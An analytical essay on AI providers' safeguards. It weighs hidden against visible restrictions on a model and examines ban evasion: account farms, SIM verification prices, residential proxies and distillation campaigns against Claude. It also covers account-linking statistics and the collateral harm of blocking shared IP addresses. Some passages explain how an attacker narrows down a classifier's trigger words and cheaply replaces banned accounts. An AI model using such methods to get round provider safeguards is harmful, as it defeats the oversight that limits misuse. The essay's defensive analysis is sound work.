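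According to the revised card, early prototypes of the hidden version caused repeated reasoning failures in copies of Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic noticed because the failures led to what it calls apparent distress. It says the version it launched did not increase apparent distress, but it doesn't report how often that version's reasoning failed. An intervention meant to weaken one skill can evidently disrupt a model more broadly.

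The reversal dealt with the secrecy but not the restriction itself, so Howard's and Neyshabur's objections mostly still stand. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions entirely, but the company defended it on national security grounds. A spokesperson said the safeguards would, for example, stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

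### What a visible block tells an attacker

Anthropic's case for secrecy had some merit, because an attacker who sees a block knows immediately that the wording has failed. Suppose a prompt contains 16 technical terms, one of which triggers the classifier. The attacker can find that term in four tests by removing half the terms, checking whether the block disappears, and repeating the process with whichever half is responsible.

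To compensate, a provider has to block a wider range of requests, so that slightly rewording a harmful request doesn't get it through. This also catches more innocent people. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after Fable's release. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives after its policy change.

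Secretly weakening answers can slow an attacker more than visibly blocking requests. Suppose each new wording of a forbidden request has a 1% chance of getting through, so an attacker needs 100 tries on average. If a visible block takes five seconds to appear, 100 tries take about eight minutes. If the provider instead returns a plausible but weakened answer each time, the attacker has to test every answer. At an hour per test, 100 tries take 100 hours.

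Anthropic estimates that hidden limits affect 300 of every million requests across all users. Mowshowitz argues that the suspicion these limits create does more harm. He thinks that if users start to worry about 3% of their requests, that is much worse than openly downgrading 0.3% of them. Out of a million requests, users would worry about 30,000, and spending ten minutes checking each answer would take them 5,000 hours. Open downgrades would affect 3,000 requests, and spending ten minutes dealing with each would take 500 hours.

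| | Visible fallback | Hidden limits |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's average time to find a wording that works | About 8 minutes | About 100 hours |
| Requests affected, per million | 3,000 | 300 |
| Time that users lose to downgrades or double-checking | 500 hours | 5,000 hours |
| Harm from bad answers that users trust | Little, since users know which model answered | Unknown |

Mowshowitz's 3% is a guess about how people might react, and a less suspicious public would shift the balance, but the problem in the last row would remain. If 30 of the 300 affected requests came from innocent people, those people would get 30 weakened answers and have no particular reason to doubt them. One person might use the resulting code to compare two training methods and conclude that the better method was worse. Other researchers who had never used Claude could then waste months on the wrong method.

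The 100-hour delay also depends on how difficult the answers are to check. If weakened code crashes, the attacker will know within seconds. A well-funded AI laboratory could run 100 tests at once and finish in an hour. Hidden limits would work best on something like a chip design, where a flaw might not show up until the laboratory had spent millions. But a mistaken flag would also do the most damage there, because an innocent company would discover the flaw just as late.

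### Errors that nobody can report

Visible mistakes embarrass a provider, but they are easier to fix. By the time Understanding AI published its article, Fable was answering the protein question normally. Vaughan reports that OpenAI staff thanked the developer who was wrongly flagged for helping to tune the classifier. If either company had quietly returned a slightly worse answer, the user would probably have blamed the model or the prompt, if they noticed at all.

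A provider that hides its interventions can still look for mistakes by having staff review a sample. Reviewers can tell from a prompt whether it concerns chip design, but they may not be able to tell whether the user is a competitor or a student. A student who doesn't know about the intervention has no reason to explain who they are. Users also can't appeal a restriction they don't know about, or use any legal right to be given reasons for it.

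Secrecy creates particular problems for research on the models themselves. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks. It also reports that Fable hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of the trials, after which Opus 4.8 finished the task. Readers can therefore tell that the safeguards probably explain much of the gap. If the limits had been hidden, outside researchers would have seen only the lower score and might have underestimated Fable's coding ability.

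In Anthropic's defence, Mowshowitz rightly points out that AI companies already use training to suppress some behaviour in ways users can't see, so it is fair to ask why hidden limits are any worse. One reason is that trained behaviour is part of the model everyone uses, so researchers can measure it and warn others. A limit that depends on the topic is harder to find, because a researcher has to test the right topic. If the limit depended on the user's record, researchers with clean accounts could test every topic and find nothing.

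### The comparison with shadow banning

Social media companies have faced a similar choice with shadow banning, which means hiding a user's posts from other people, or showing them to fewer people, without telling the user. The usual argument for it is that abusers will open new accounts if they know they are banned, but may lose interest if they think their posts are merely unpopular.

The same argument could apply to AI. Someone who doesn't know that a provider has flagged their account has no reason to replace it, so the provider can keep adding to a single record. This advantage is separate from hiding which wording failed, and it would matter most for restrictions that follow the user. But a provider can get it by quietly monitoring the account, without also giving the user bad answers.

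A shadow ban is also easier to detect than silent rewriting, because an author can log out or ask a friend to check whether a post appears. Silent rewriting has no equally simple test, since a model can give different answers to the same question even without rewriting. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of a certain kind of problem, and a hidden limit reduces this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a user would need about 80 attempts from the restricted account and another 80 from an unrestricted one, which few people would bother to make.

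Silent rewriting also differs in its consequences from a shadow ban, which takes away an author's audience but leaves the posts unchanged. Rewriting prompts can give people false or incomplete information, which they may rely on at work or pass on to others. An unfair shadow ban doesn't put errors into someone's work, though it can harm them if they depend on an audience for a living.

Outside researchers struggle to establish whether shadow bans reduce abuse, because they often can't tell a restricted account from an unpopular one. Companies and their critics also disagree about what counts as a shadow ban. In 2018 Twitter denied that it shadow banned anyone but acknowledged that it ranked some accounts' posts lower. A platform could test the practice by randomly giving some rule-breakers a visible restriction and others a hidden one, then counting how many in each group stopped and how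 many came back under new names. AI providers could test secrecy the same way, ideally with hidden monitoring instead of weakened answers. Without such a test, the idea that hidden restrictions discourage people from returning is plausible but not a strong enough reason to mislead users.

### Keeping the method secret but not its use

A provider can tell users when it applies a safeguard without revealing how the safeguard works. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published a summary of its cybersecurity safeguards but left out details that could help attackers. It could withhold those details and still notify users when it switched their model. A notice can name the model that answered without revealing which words caused the switch.

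Even a vague notice lets an attacker know that an attempt failed. But each visible block also adds a flag to the attacker's record, and the provider can limit further attempts by cutting them off after, for example, five flags. A provider that keeps good records therefore has less need for secrecy.

This defence is much weaker against someone who can easily replace a banned account, because they can use what they learned from the first five blocks to word their next five attempts. That may be why Anthropic wanted hidden limits for foreign laboratories in particular. Making it harder for banned users to return under a new identity would address the same weakness without misleading users about the answers they receive.

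## How banned users return, and how providers link their accounts

A ban costs a requester whatever it takes to get another account. For someone with a spare email address, that may be a few minutes' work. People who need hundreds of accounts can turn to an account farm, an operation that creates or buys accounts in bulk and replaces those that providers ban. In either case, the cost of carrying on is the price of a replacement account, *p*, divided by the number of requests it yields before the next ban, *n*:

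cost per request = *p* / *n*

A $5 account that lasts for 5,000 requests costs a tenth of a cent per request. If the provider bans it after 50 requests, the cost rises to ten cents per request. Making accounts 100 times more expensive would have the same effect, but it could put off honest newcomers. Banning accounts sooner leaves less time to gather evidence, so it risks more mistakes.

### What a replacement account costs

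Account farms use banks of SIM cards to pass phone checks, and some sell the texted verification codes separately. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces a price index for these codes, built from public listings by some of the biggest sellers. The accompanying paper in *Science*, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

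The table gives the index's average prices for the year to July 2025. The last two columns show the resulting cost per 1,000 requests if accounts last 670 requests (the average in some real campaigns described below) or only ten.

| Country of the phone number | One verification | 1,000 requests, 670 per account | 1,000 requests, 10 per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.15 | $10 |
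| United States | $0.26 | $0.39 | $26 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $4.84 | $324 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $7.36 | $493 |

These prices cover only the phone check and are averages across many platforms, not prices for ChatGPT or Claude. A paid plan adds the cost of a subscription or a stolen card. Some codes also fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, codes from one big supplier worked 21% of the time, and codes from another worked more than 90% of the time. If buyers had to pay 26 cents for every code, including those that failed, each successful verification would cost an average of $1.24 with the first supplier and 29 cents with the second.

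Much of that gap comes from the type of SIM. Virtual numbers, which companies rent in bulk for business use, often carry data that reveals their origin, and many platforms now refuse them. A number from a physical SIM looks like any other customer's. Japanese and Australian numbers are expensive because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo ID.

High prices for Japanese numbers do little to protect a provider that also accepts British ones, since a farm will buy the cheapest number that works. The index offers some evidence of this. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from. The index showed no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily pass as one from another. National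 laws seem to have a similarly local effect. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling foreign ones.

Cost per request is the right measure for someone who wants many answers, but someone who wants one forbidden answer cares about the cost per success. In the earlier example of a cut-off after five flags, each account has about a 5% chance of success, so the requester needs about 20 accounts on average. These would cost $5 with US phone numbers and $100 with Japanese ones. If the classifier let through only one try in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the requester would need about 2,000 accounts, at $520 or $9,900. Raising the price of accounts therefore helps a provider much more if it already has a good classifier.

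### Why newcomers have to be distrusted

Two older pieces of theory explain why cheap accounts damage reputation scores so much. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, studied and named the problem of one participant in a network posing as many. A network might try to prevent this by making each participant prove that it has some resource, for instance by solving a puzzle that takes a computer a minute. But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. Douceur showed that an attacker with 1,000 times that participant's resources can therefore pass as 1,000 participants. If the tests don't all take place at once, the attacker can reuse the same resources to create any number of identities.

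Phone checks have the same weakness. A provider can't ask for more than one number, because most honest people have only one, so a farm with 20,000 SIM cards can pass as 20,000 people. Douceur, writing about networks with no central authority, concluded that only a trusted one could reliably keep identities distinct. An AI provider can act as that authority, but its accounts are only as distinct as the identifiers it checks, which range from email addresses to passports.

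*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, models a community that can't stop people from changing their names. Strangers meet in pairs and can either cooperate or cheat. Each player can see the other's record, but only under the current name. If everyone trusted newcomers, a player could cheat, take a new name and cheat again. Friedman and Resnick showed that no arrangement produces much more cooperation than one in which newcomers are treated badly until they have built a record of cooperating.

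For an AI provider, dues could mean a month of low usage limits and stricter filters. Suppose a misuser gains *g* from each account, a replacement costs *p*, and the dues are a nuisance worth *d*. Returning stops being worthwhile when:

*p* + *d* > *g*

If a misuser gains $50 per account and a replacement costs 26 cents, the dues must be worth almost $50 to deter them. Honest newcomers face the same dues, so with 10,000 of them for each returning misuser, deterring one person imposes about $500,000 worth of nuisance. A phone check compares well because honest people already own a phone, so it raises *p* for farms with little burden on anyone else.

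Farms can also build up an account's standing before selling it. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a security company's survey of account sellers, found "high trust" Google advertising accounts listed at between £5 and €300. Another site sold TikTok accounts that were new, already had 1,000 followers, or had apparently passed China's real-name check. A provider that relaxes its limits for older accounts should therefore be ready to tighten them again if an account's device, location and habits all change at once. However, a legitimate user who buys a new laptop and moves abroad would look much the same.

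### Borrowed home connections

A farm's accounts are easy to spot if they all connect from one address. VPNs help hide this, but most VPN servers are in data centres, whose addresses a provider can look up and treat with suspicion. Residential proxies are harder to deal with because they relay traffic through household connections, so it appears to come from ordinary homes.

The owners of those connections often don't know that others are using them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) explains that the relay software may come preinstalled on a cheap streaming box or hidden inside an app. In July 2026, Google, the FBI and others acted against one such network, NetNut, which Google estimated had at least 2 million devices. In one week of June, Google's analysts had seen 316 separate groups of attackers using suspected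 NetNut connections.

Two million connections would be enough to give each of 24,000 fraudulent accounts its own home IP address, with about 80 to spare for each. A provider that looked for accounts sharing an address would then find none.

Google had already acted against another network, IPIDEA, in January. According to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*, more than 550 groups had used IPIDEA's addresses in one week. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) says Google's action affected millions of consumer devices. The June count is lower, but it covers a different network, so it isn't evidence that proxy use had fallen. The groups in both counts were mostly breaking into companies' systems, so neither count measures how many people use residential proxies to get back into a chatbot.

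Takedowns probably raise costs for a while. But after the January action, Google Threat Intelligence Group observed proxy operators that had lost their own devices buying capacity from competitors. Google also believes many well-known proxy brands were reselling NetNut under their own names. A customer of one of those brands might notice only a change in price or speed.

### The distillation campaigns against Claude

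The most detailed public account of mass ban evasion at an AI provider comes from Anthropic. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so it says the laboratories bought access from resellers. Anthropic calls these resellers proxy services, but they sell the use of accounts, unlike residential proxies, which relay traffic.

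The resellers spread requests across many accounts, on Anthropic's own API and on cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans one account, another takes its place. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the pattern harder to see.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. At the average US price for a phone verification, verifying 24,000 accounts would have cost about $6,200, or about 0.04 cents per exchange. The true cost was certainly higher, since the accounts also needed payment methods and the resellers wanted a profit. But even at $20 per account, the total would have been $480,000, or three cents per exchange, which a well-funded laboratory could easily afford.

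The average hides large differences between the campaigns:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the prompts were after | How Anthropic traced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and censorship-safe versions of political questions | Shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, and vision | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
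| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure, checked against the company's public product plans |

Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means between 200 and 900, the average account produced between about 3,800 and 17,000 exchanges, far more than 670. Moonshot used several types of account, which Anthropic says made them harder to recognise as one operation. This variety may have kept each account active for longer.

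None of these figures is quite the *n* in the formula, because Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges each account completed before it was banned. Some accounts may have been idle spares, and others may still have been running when Anthropic did its count. Anthropic also describes its evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders can't check how firmly it connects the accounts to the laboratories. MiniMax's behaviour is at least suggestive, because its accounts moved nearly half their traffic to a new model within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing it mid-campaign.

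Anthropic responded by building tools to detect coordinated accounts and by tightening verification for students, security researchers and start-ups, the routes that it says fraudsters exploited most. This raises *p* in the formula where accounts had been cheapest. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, again lists illicit distillation among the operations the company had disrupted since December, including one case that involved its strongest class of models. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a report by The Hacker News, puts the number of laboratories at seven. It attributes 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba, about nine times the total for all three campaigns in February. The methods included stolen credit cards and API keys.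 A stolen key is especially useful for evasion because it comes with an honest customer's reputation, and that customer may be billed for its use.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. If the whole reduction came from banning accounts sooner, the cost per exchange would have risen between tenfold and a hundredfold. A 90% cut to an operation of 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as in all the February campaigns together, while a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. The estimate depends on Anthropic recognising distillers' traffic. A laboratory that managed to look like an ordinary customer would drop out of the count and make the defences seem more effective than they were.

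### How a provider decides that two accounts match

To link accounts, a provider looks for features they share, such as a card, a device, an address or active hours. Each match has a likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds that one person owns both accounts, just as each flag in a reputation score multiplies the odds of misuse. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) set out this approach for finding the same person in different sets of records.

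If 60% of returning users are active at the same hours as on their banned account, and 10% of unrelated users are also active at those hours, then a match on hours multiplies the odds that two accounts belong to one person by six. If half of returning users reuse a payment card, and only one in 100 million pairs of unrelated users share one, then a shared card multiplies those odds by 50 million.

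Even 50 million is less decisive than it sounds, because a large provider compares so many accounts. If a provider has 100 million accounts and its test wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, the test will link about 100 innocent people to each banned user. With 10,000 banned users, that makes about a million wrong links.

The next table applies invented but plausible rates to 100 million accounts. It assumes the banned person has opened exactly one new account.

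| What matches | Chance that the returning user matches | Strangers who match | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | 50% | 100 | 0.5% |
| Browser fingerprint | 40% | 10,000 | 0.004% |
| Payment card | 50% | 1 | 33% |
| Address and fingerprint, if unrelated | 20% | 0.01 | 95% |
| Address and fingerprint, if a tenth of the people at the address have the same fingerprint | 20% | 10 | 2% |

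Two weak signals can combine into a strong one, as the fourth row shows, but only if strangers who match on one are no more likely than anyone else to match on the other. The last row is closer to the case of an office that bought everyone the same laptop. There, a match on both signals is correct only 2% of the time, but a provider that assumed the signals were unrelated would be 95% sure of it.

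A provider can reduce the number of strangers it wrongly links to a banned user by comparing fewer accounts. If it checks only the 2 million accounts opened in the month after a ban, a false-match rate of one in a million produces two wrong links instead of 100. This narrower search would miss an account the person opened before the ban, or one they bought from an account farm that had kept it for a year.

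### How weak links join strangers

A provider can treat the matches as a graph in which each account is a point and each match is a line between two points. The simplest way to find groups is to put two accounts in the same group whenever a path of lines connects them. This is useful against farms, because a farm may avoid using one card for all its accounts but still use a few cards on more than one account.

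The same method can connect people who have nothing to do with each other. Imagine that a banned man's sister once paid for her account with his card, and that she shares an office IP address with a colleague. The colleague has also logged in on a library computer where a student has logged in. Three links now connect the student to the banned man, although the two share no card, address or device. If each link had a 90% chance of joining two accounts of the same person, and the errors were independent, a chain of three links would be right 73% of the time and a chain of ten only 35%.

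In a large graph, the groups can suddenly become enormous. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed around 1960 that if lines connect points at random, the groups stay small as long as each point has fewer than one line on average. Above that level, one giant group forms. With 100 million accounts, a false-match rate of one in 200 million gives each account half a false link on average, and the typical account is in a group of about two. At one in 50 million, each account averages two false links, and about 80% of accounts join a single group. At one in a million, practically every account is linked to every banned user.

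In practice, false matches cluster within families, offices and universities rather than occurring at random, so a careless provider would be more likely to link all the accounts on a campus than all of its accounts. It can reduce the damage by ignoring any address or device that more than a handful of accounts share, and by requiring a new account to match several members of a group instead of just one. An account farm could evade the first rule by using addresses that many other accounts use, and the second by keeping to one overlap per account.

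Larger farms are easier to link, however, because every pair of accounts is another chance for the operator to slip up. A network of 20,000 accounts contains about 200 million pairs. If the operator slips up on only one pair in 1,000, the provider still has 200,000 links to find. A person who comes back once creates only one pair, so the provider has one chance to link the accounts. This may be why Anthropic could describe large campaigns with confidence while OpenAI overlooked one person's second account.

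### The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence, and OpenAI banned it after a human reviewer assessed it. According to the authorities, on 10 February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed two relatives at home and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, that the company had a system for identifying people who return after a ban, including bans for violence. However, OpenAI discovered the shooter's second ChatGPT account only after the shooter's name became public. It then passed the account to the police.

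OpenAI hasn't explained why its system missed the account or how the name led to it. The name may have appeared in the account's details. If so, comparing names might have found the account sooner, but for someone with a common name, it would also turn up thousands of strangers. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reported in April that the contents and dates of the second account were still not public. Without them, nobody outside the investigation can judge whether linking the accounts earlier would have changed anything.

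Families of the victims sued OpenAI that month, mainly because it had not alerted the police. One suit also argues that the ban was hardly a ban, citing a help page where OpenAI allegedly told people with deactivated accounts that they could register again immediately with another email address, or with a variation on the old one that delivers to the same inbox. According to Futurism, the suits say the advice also allowed people to reuse the same address after 30 days. OpenAI called the second account an evasion of its safeguards, while the plaintiffs say the shooter just followed the company's instructions. OpenAI declined to comment to Mother Jones on specific allegations in the suit.

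If the page did include that advice, it may have been meant for people who had lost an account for a harmless reason, such as a failed age check. But it would also have let someone banned over violence get a replacement account with almost no effort. The provider would have passed up one of the easiest ways to link accounts, because it can recognise two variations of one email address without knowing anything else about the user. No source establishes that the shooter used this method.

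In the letter, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would strengthen its detection of repeat violators, prioritize the most dangerous ones, and periodically review the thresholds at which its systems flag possible violence. Prioritizing the most dangerous makes sense given the numbers above. If OpenAI compared new accounts with only 500 people banned over credible threats, instead of with everyone it had ever banned, its staff would have time to examine even quite weak matches. An innocent person flagged by such a match would then face a staff review instead of an automatic ban.

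Two months later, OpenAI published its policy on banning a violator's other accounts and named repeated attempts at misuse as one of the hard cases it was working on. It gave no figures on how often banned people return or how often it catches them. When 30 more people sued in September, OpenAI still said it had not known of the second account until after the shooting, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

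The case also shows a drawback of bans. A provider watching an account can see whether the conversations become more alarming, but a ban ends that, and a person who returns unnoticed starts with an empty record. Threat assessment experts told Mother Jones that perpetrators often get past technology companies' restrictions and go on refining their plans. This doesn't justify leaving a dangerous person's account open, since the model might help them, but a provider should decide how it will handle a return before it imposes the ban.

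### Counting the returns that a provider misses

A provider can use a method from ecology to estimate how many returning users it has missed. Researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose that card matches find 400 returning users and device matches find 300, with 120 people on both lists. Card matching has found 120 of the 300 people on the device list, or 40%. If it also finds 40% of all returning users, there are about 1,000 of them (400 / 0.4). The two methods together have caught 580, so they have missed about 420.

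The estimate is accurate only if using a new card is unrelated to using a new device. In practice, a careful person will change both, and a careless one will change neither. The two lists therefore overlap more than they would by chance, so the true number of missed users is higher than the estimate.

A provider could test its linking system more directly by having staff or contractors open accounts, get them banned and come back in various ways. If the system found 30 of 100 returning accounts, the provider would have a rough detection rate for people of similar skill. It could also measure false matches by counting the unrelated accounts that the system linked to the testers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such a result, which would be more informative than the number of accounts banned. That number rises both when detection improves and when more banned people return.

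### Sharing signals between companies

Someone banned by Anthropic can start again with a clean record at OpenAI or Google without hiding their identity. Companies can close this gap by sharing what they find. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators of distillation with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. It also said that industry partners who had seen the same behaviour on their own services had helped it identify some of the laboratories doing the distillation.

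Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. It cited people familiar with the matter. The report is about attempts to copy models. Sharing a list of addresses and prompt patterns used by a laboratory raises fewer privacy concerns than sharing a list of individuals banned for what they typed.

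Sharing can raise the price of accounts as well as reduce what they yield. Anton Dek, one of the leaders of the Cambridge index, points out that a single SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so farms recover the card's cost from a few popular ones and profit from the rest. If a card costs $5 and its owner sells 50 verifications, each has to bring in at least ten cents. If companies pooled the numbers they had caught, and the card became useless after five sales, each sale would have to bring in at least a dollar. This would work best if many kinds of platform took part, since AI providers are only a small part of the market.

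Mistakes would spread in the same way. If three companies each have a 1% chance of wrongly banning a certain person, and each acts automatically on the others' bans, that person has about a 3% chance of losing all three services at once. If the companies decide separately and their errors are independent, the chance is about one in a million. The mistake would also be hard to correct, because an appeal to one company might not remove the ban that the other two had copied.

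Hashing shared phone numbers would protect privacy even less than hashing email addresses does, because a computer can try every possible number. Companies can limit these risks by attaching a reason and an expiry date to each signal they share, and by treating another company's signal as grounds for a closer look instead of a ban. It would still be useful to know that a stolen card had turned up at two providers on the same day, even if neither acted on that evidence alone.

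## Who else is hit when a shared address is blocked

Blocking an IP address also blocks everyone else who uses it. According to ARIN's *IP Addresses Through 2025* (2026), more than 30 billion connected devices share about 3 billion IPv4 addresses, an average of about ten per address. Blocks do the most harm at addresses that serve hundreds or thousands of unrelated people.

### How sharing changes the odds

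Suppose one user in 10,000 misuses a model, and misusers are no more common at one address than at another. The chance that an address with *n* users has at least one misuser is:

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

The last column of the table assumes that the provider detects every misuser and blocks the whole address.

| People using the address | Chance that at least one is a misuser | Honest people blocked per misuser |
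|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.04% | 3 |
| 256 | 2.5% | About 250 |
| 5,000 | 39% | About 3,900 |
| 20,000 | 86% | About 8,600 |

An honest person can be blocked for someone else's misuse only if they share an address with that person or have an address that person used before them. Someone who shares an address with 4,999 others has a 39% chance of sharing it with at least one misuser.

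Two hypothetical countries each have a million users, 100 of whom are misusers. In the first, everyone has their own address, so the provider can block the misusers' 100 addresses without cutting off any honest people. In the second, 5,000 people share each address. About 79 of the 200 addresses have at least one misuser, and blocking them cuts off about 393,000 honest people.

### Adding up flags by address

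A shared address can come under suspicion even if nobody using it has done anything wrong. Suppose each person sends 200 prompts a month and the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of them, the rate Anthropic reports for its own system. One person would get a false flag about every ten months, while 5,000 people together would get about 500 a month.

If the provider blocks any address that gets five flags in a month, the shared address will reach the limit in about seven hours. An honest person with their own address has about a one in 14 million chance of reaching it in a month. The neighbourhood collects flags just by sending a lot of prompts, as a heavy user would.

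Dividing the flags by the number of users is fairer, but it also hides misusers. Someone who collects 50 flags on their own address has a score of 50. If the same person joins the shared address, that address's total rises from 500 to 550, and its score rises from 0.10 to 0.11 flags per person. A provider can't do much with a difference that small, so it has to look for the person another way.

### What Cloudflare measured

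Cloudflare researchers have tested whether websites treat shared addresses more harshly. In 2025, Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, described a classifier that sorts addresses into three groups: carrier-grade NAT, VPNs and proxies, and addresses with a single subscriber. Internet providers don't mark their traffic as coming from carrier-grade NAT, so the researchers first had to collect examples to train the classifier:

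- They used traceroute, a tool that lists the equipment a message passes through, on more than 9,000 measurement devices around the world. If the route from a device to its own public address included an address from a range reserved for carrier-grade NAT, the device was probably behind one.
- They searched the public names that internet providers give their addresses for terms such as "cgnat". Because these names can be out of date, they also checked customer and market reports to confirm that the provider used carrier-grade NAT.
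- For VPNs and proxies, they used public directories. They also subscribed to several VPNs and connected to their own server to see which addresses appeared.

*An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, by Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues, describes a collection of 215,770 carrier-grade NAT addresses, 179,448 VPN and proxy addresses, and 878,560 single-subscriber addresses.

The classifier relies mainly on how varied the requests from an address are. A program that scans websites may send as many requests as a whole town, but its requests look alike, whereas a town's requests come from many kinds of browser and go to many unrelated sites. To distinguish carrier-grade NAT from VPNs, the classifier also uses the block of 256 addresses around each one. Internet providers tend to use large blocks for carrier-grade NAT, while VPN addresses are more scattered.

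The classifier was right about 98% of the time on addresses from blocks it had not seen in training, and 96% of the time on separate data from a list of proxies and a mobile provider. Most of its mistakes were VPN or proxy addresses that it labelled as carrier-grade NAT, usually in blocks that also served ordinary broadband customers. Residential proxies use addresses in such blocks, so the classifier may be least accurate on the connections most useful to account farms.

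The researchers then compared how Cloudflare and its customers treated the different groups:

| | Carrier-grade NAT addresses | Comparison addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | About 16 times as many | 1 |
| Requests that Cloudflare labelled as bots, median | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Requests that Cloudflare labelled as bots, mean | 7% | 13.1% |
| How often websites rate limited them | 3 times as often | 1 |

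The means differ because some of the comparison addresses sent only bot traffic, while bots made up less than 15% of traffic from most carrier-grade NAT addresses. Carrier-grade NAT traffic was more human on average, yet websites limited it three times as often. The researchers found no bias in Cloudflare's own bot detection. They think customers' rules are probably the cause, because those rules catch legitimate traffic when many people share an address.

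This explanation is plausible because addresses with 16 times the traffic are more likely to reach a limit on requests per address. If both ratios compare average addresses, websites limited carrier-grade NAT less often per request. Even so, when a shared address reaches its limit, everyone behind it has to wait. Giotsas and Fayed don't report how many people the limits affected or for how long. Their study covers websites in general, so it is only indirect evidence about AI providers, although OpenAI uses Cloudflare to filter traffic.

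### Which regions bear the cost

North American and European organisations received the largest blocks of IPv4 addresses decades ago, and regions that came online later got what was left. Giotsas and Fayed found that carrier-grade NAT accounts for a larger share of addresses in Africa and in Central and South-East Asia than elsewhere. African networks also had the most kinds of browser per address, which suggests that more people share each one.

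Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, identified shared addresses by their daily traffic patterns in the logs of a large content delivery network, a company that delivers websites from servers near their visitors. One household's internet use is erratic, but the combined use of many households rises and falls smoothly each day. In tests, this smooth pattern became reliable once they combined the traffic of 45 to 160 subscribers, so they estimate that most of the addresses they identified serve at least 50 to 100 subscribers.

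Only 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses met this standard, but 41.1% of IPv4 requests came from them. The table covers traffic from internet providers, including mobile carriers.

| Region | Share of IPv4 traffic from massively shared addresses | Share of that shared traffic from mobile networks |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 54% | 36% |
| Africa | 51% | 66% |
| South America | 50% | 20% |
| North America | 29% | 26% |
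| Europe | 23% | 52% |
| Oceania | 20% | 10% |

Some countries are far above their region's average. Massively shared addresses accounted for 97% of traffic in Somalia and 92% in Ethiopia. The global share rose from 36% in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025.

Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, question whether a shortage of addresses explains these differences. In a sample of Cloudflare's traffic, 5% of addresses sent 55% of the web requests, but the number of addresses a country had per person was a poor predictor of how concentrated its traffic was. The researchers suspect that individual internet providers' decisions matter more.

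That finding is weaker evidence against the shortage explanation than it seems. Habib and colleagues measured how unevenly a country's requests were distributed among its addresses. If each address in a country had 1,000 users, the distribution could be perfectly even, and the country would then get the lowest possible score. A country could therefore be very short of addresses without its traffic looking concentrated. The study does support the narrower point that a provider can't tell how many people share an address from its country alone.

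OpenAI doesn't list the "high-risk" areas where connecting can trigger a block. If those areas overlap with the regions where address sharing is most common, people there would be at risk of being blocked for both reasons.

### Schools, universities and offices

Most documented cases at AI companies are forum complaints, and their causes are often uncertain. The clearest come from teachers. In *Chat.openai for several students*, a computer science teacher at a technical high school described pupils trying to create ChatGPT accounts on the school's network. The pupils could not continue after seeing a message that too many users had the same IP address. In *When i let my students make an account in ChatGpt*, the teacher of an adult course reported that students' sign-ups led to a temporary block that also affected the teacher.

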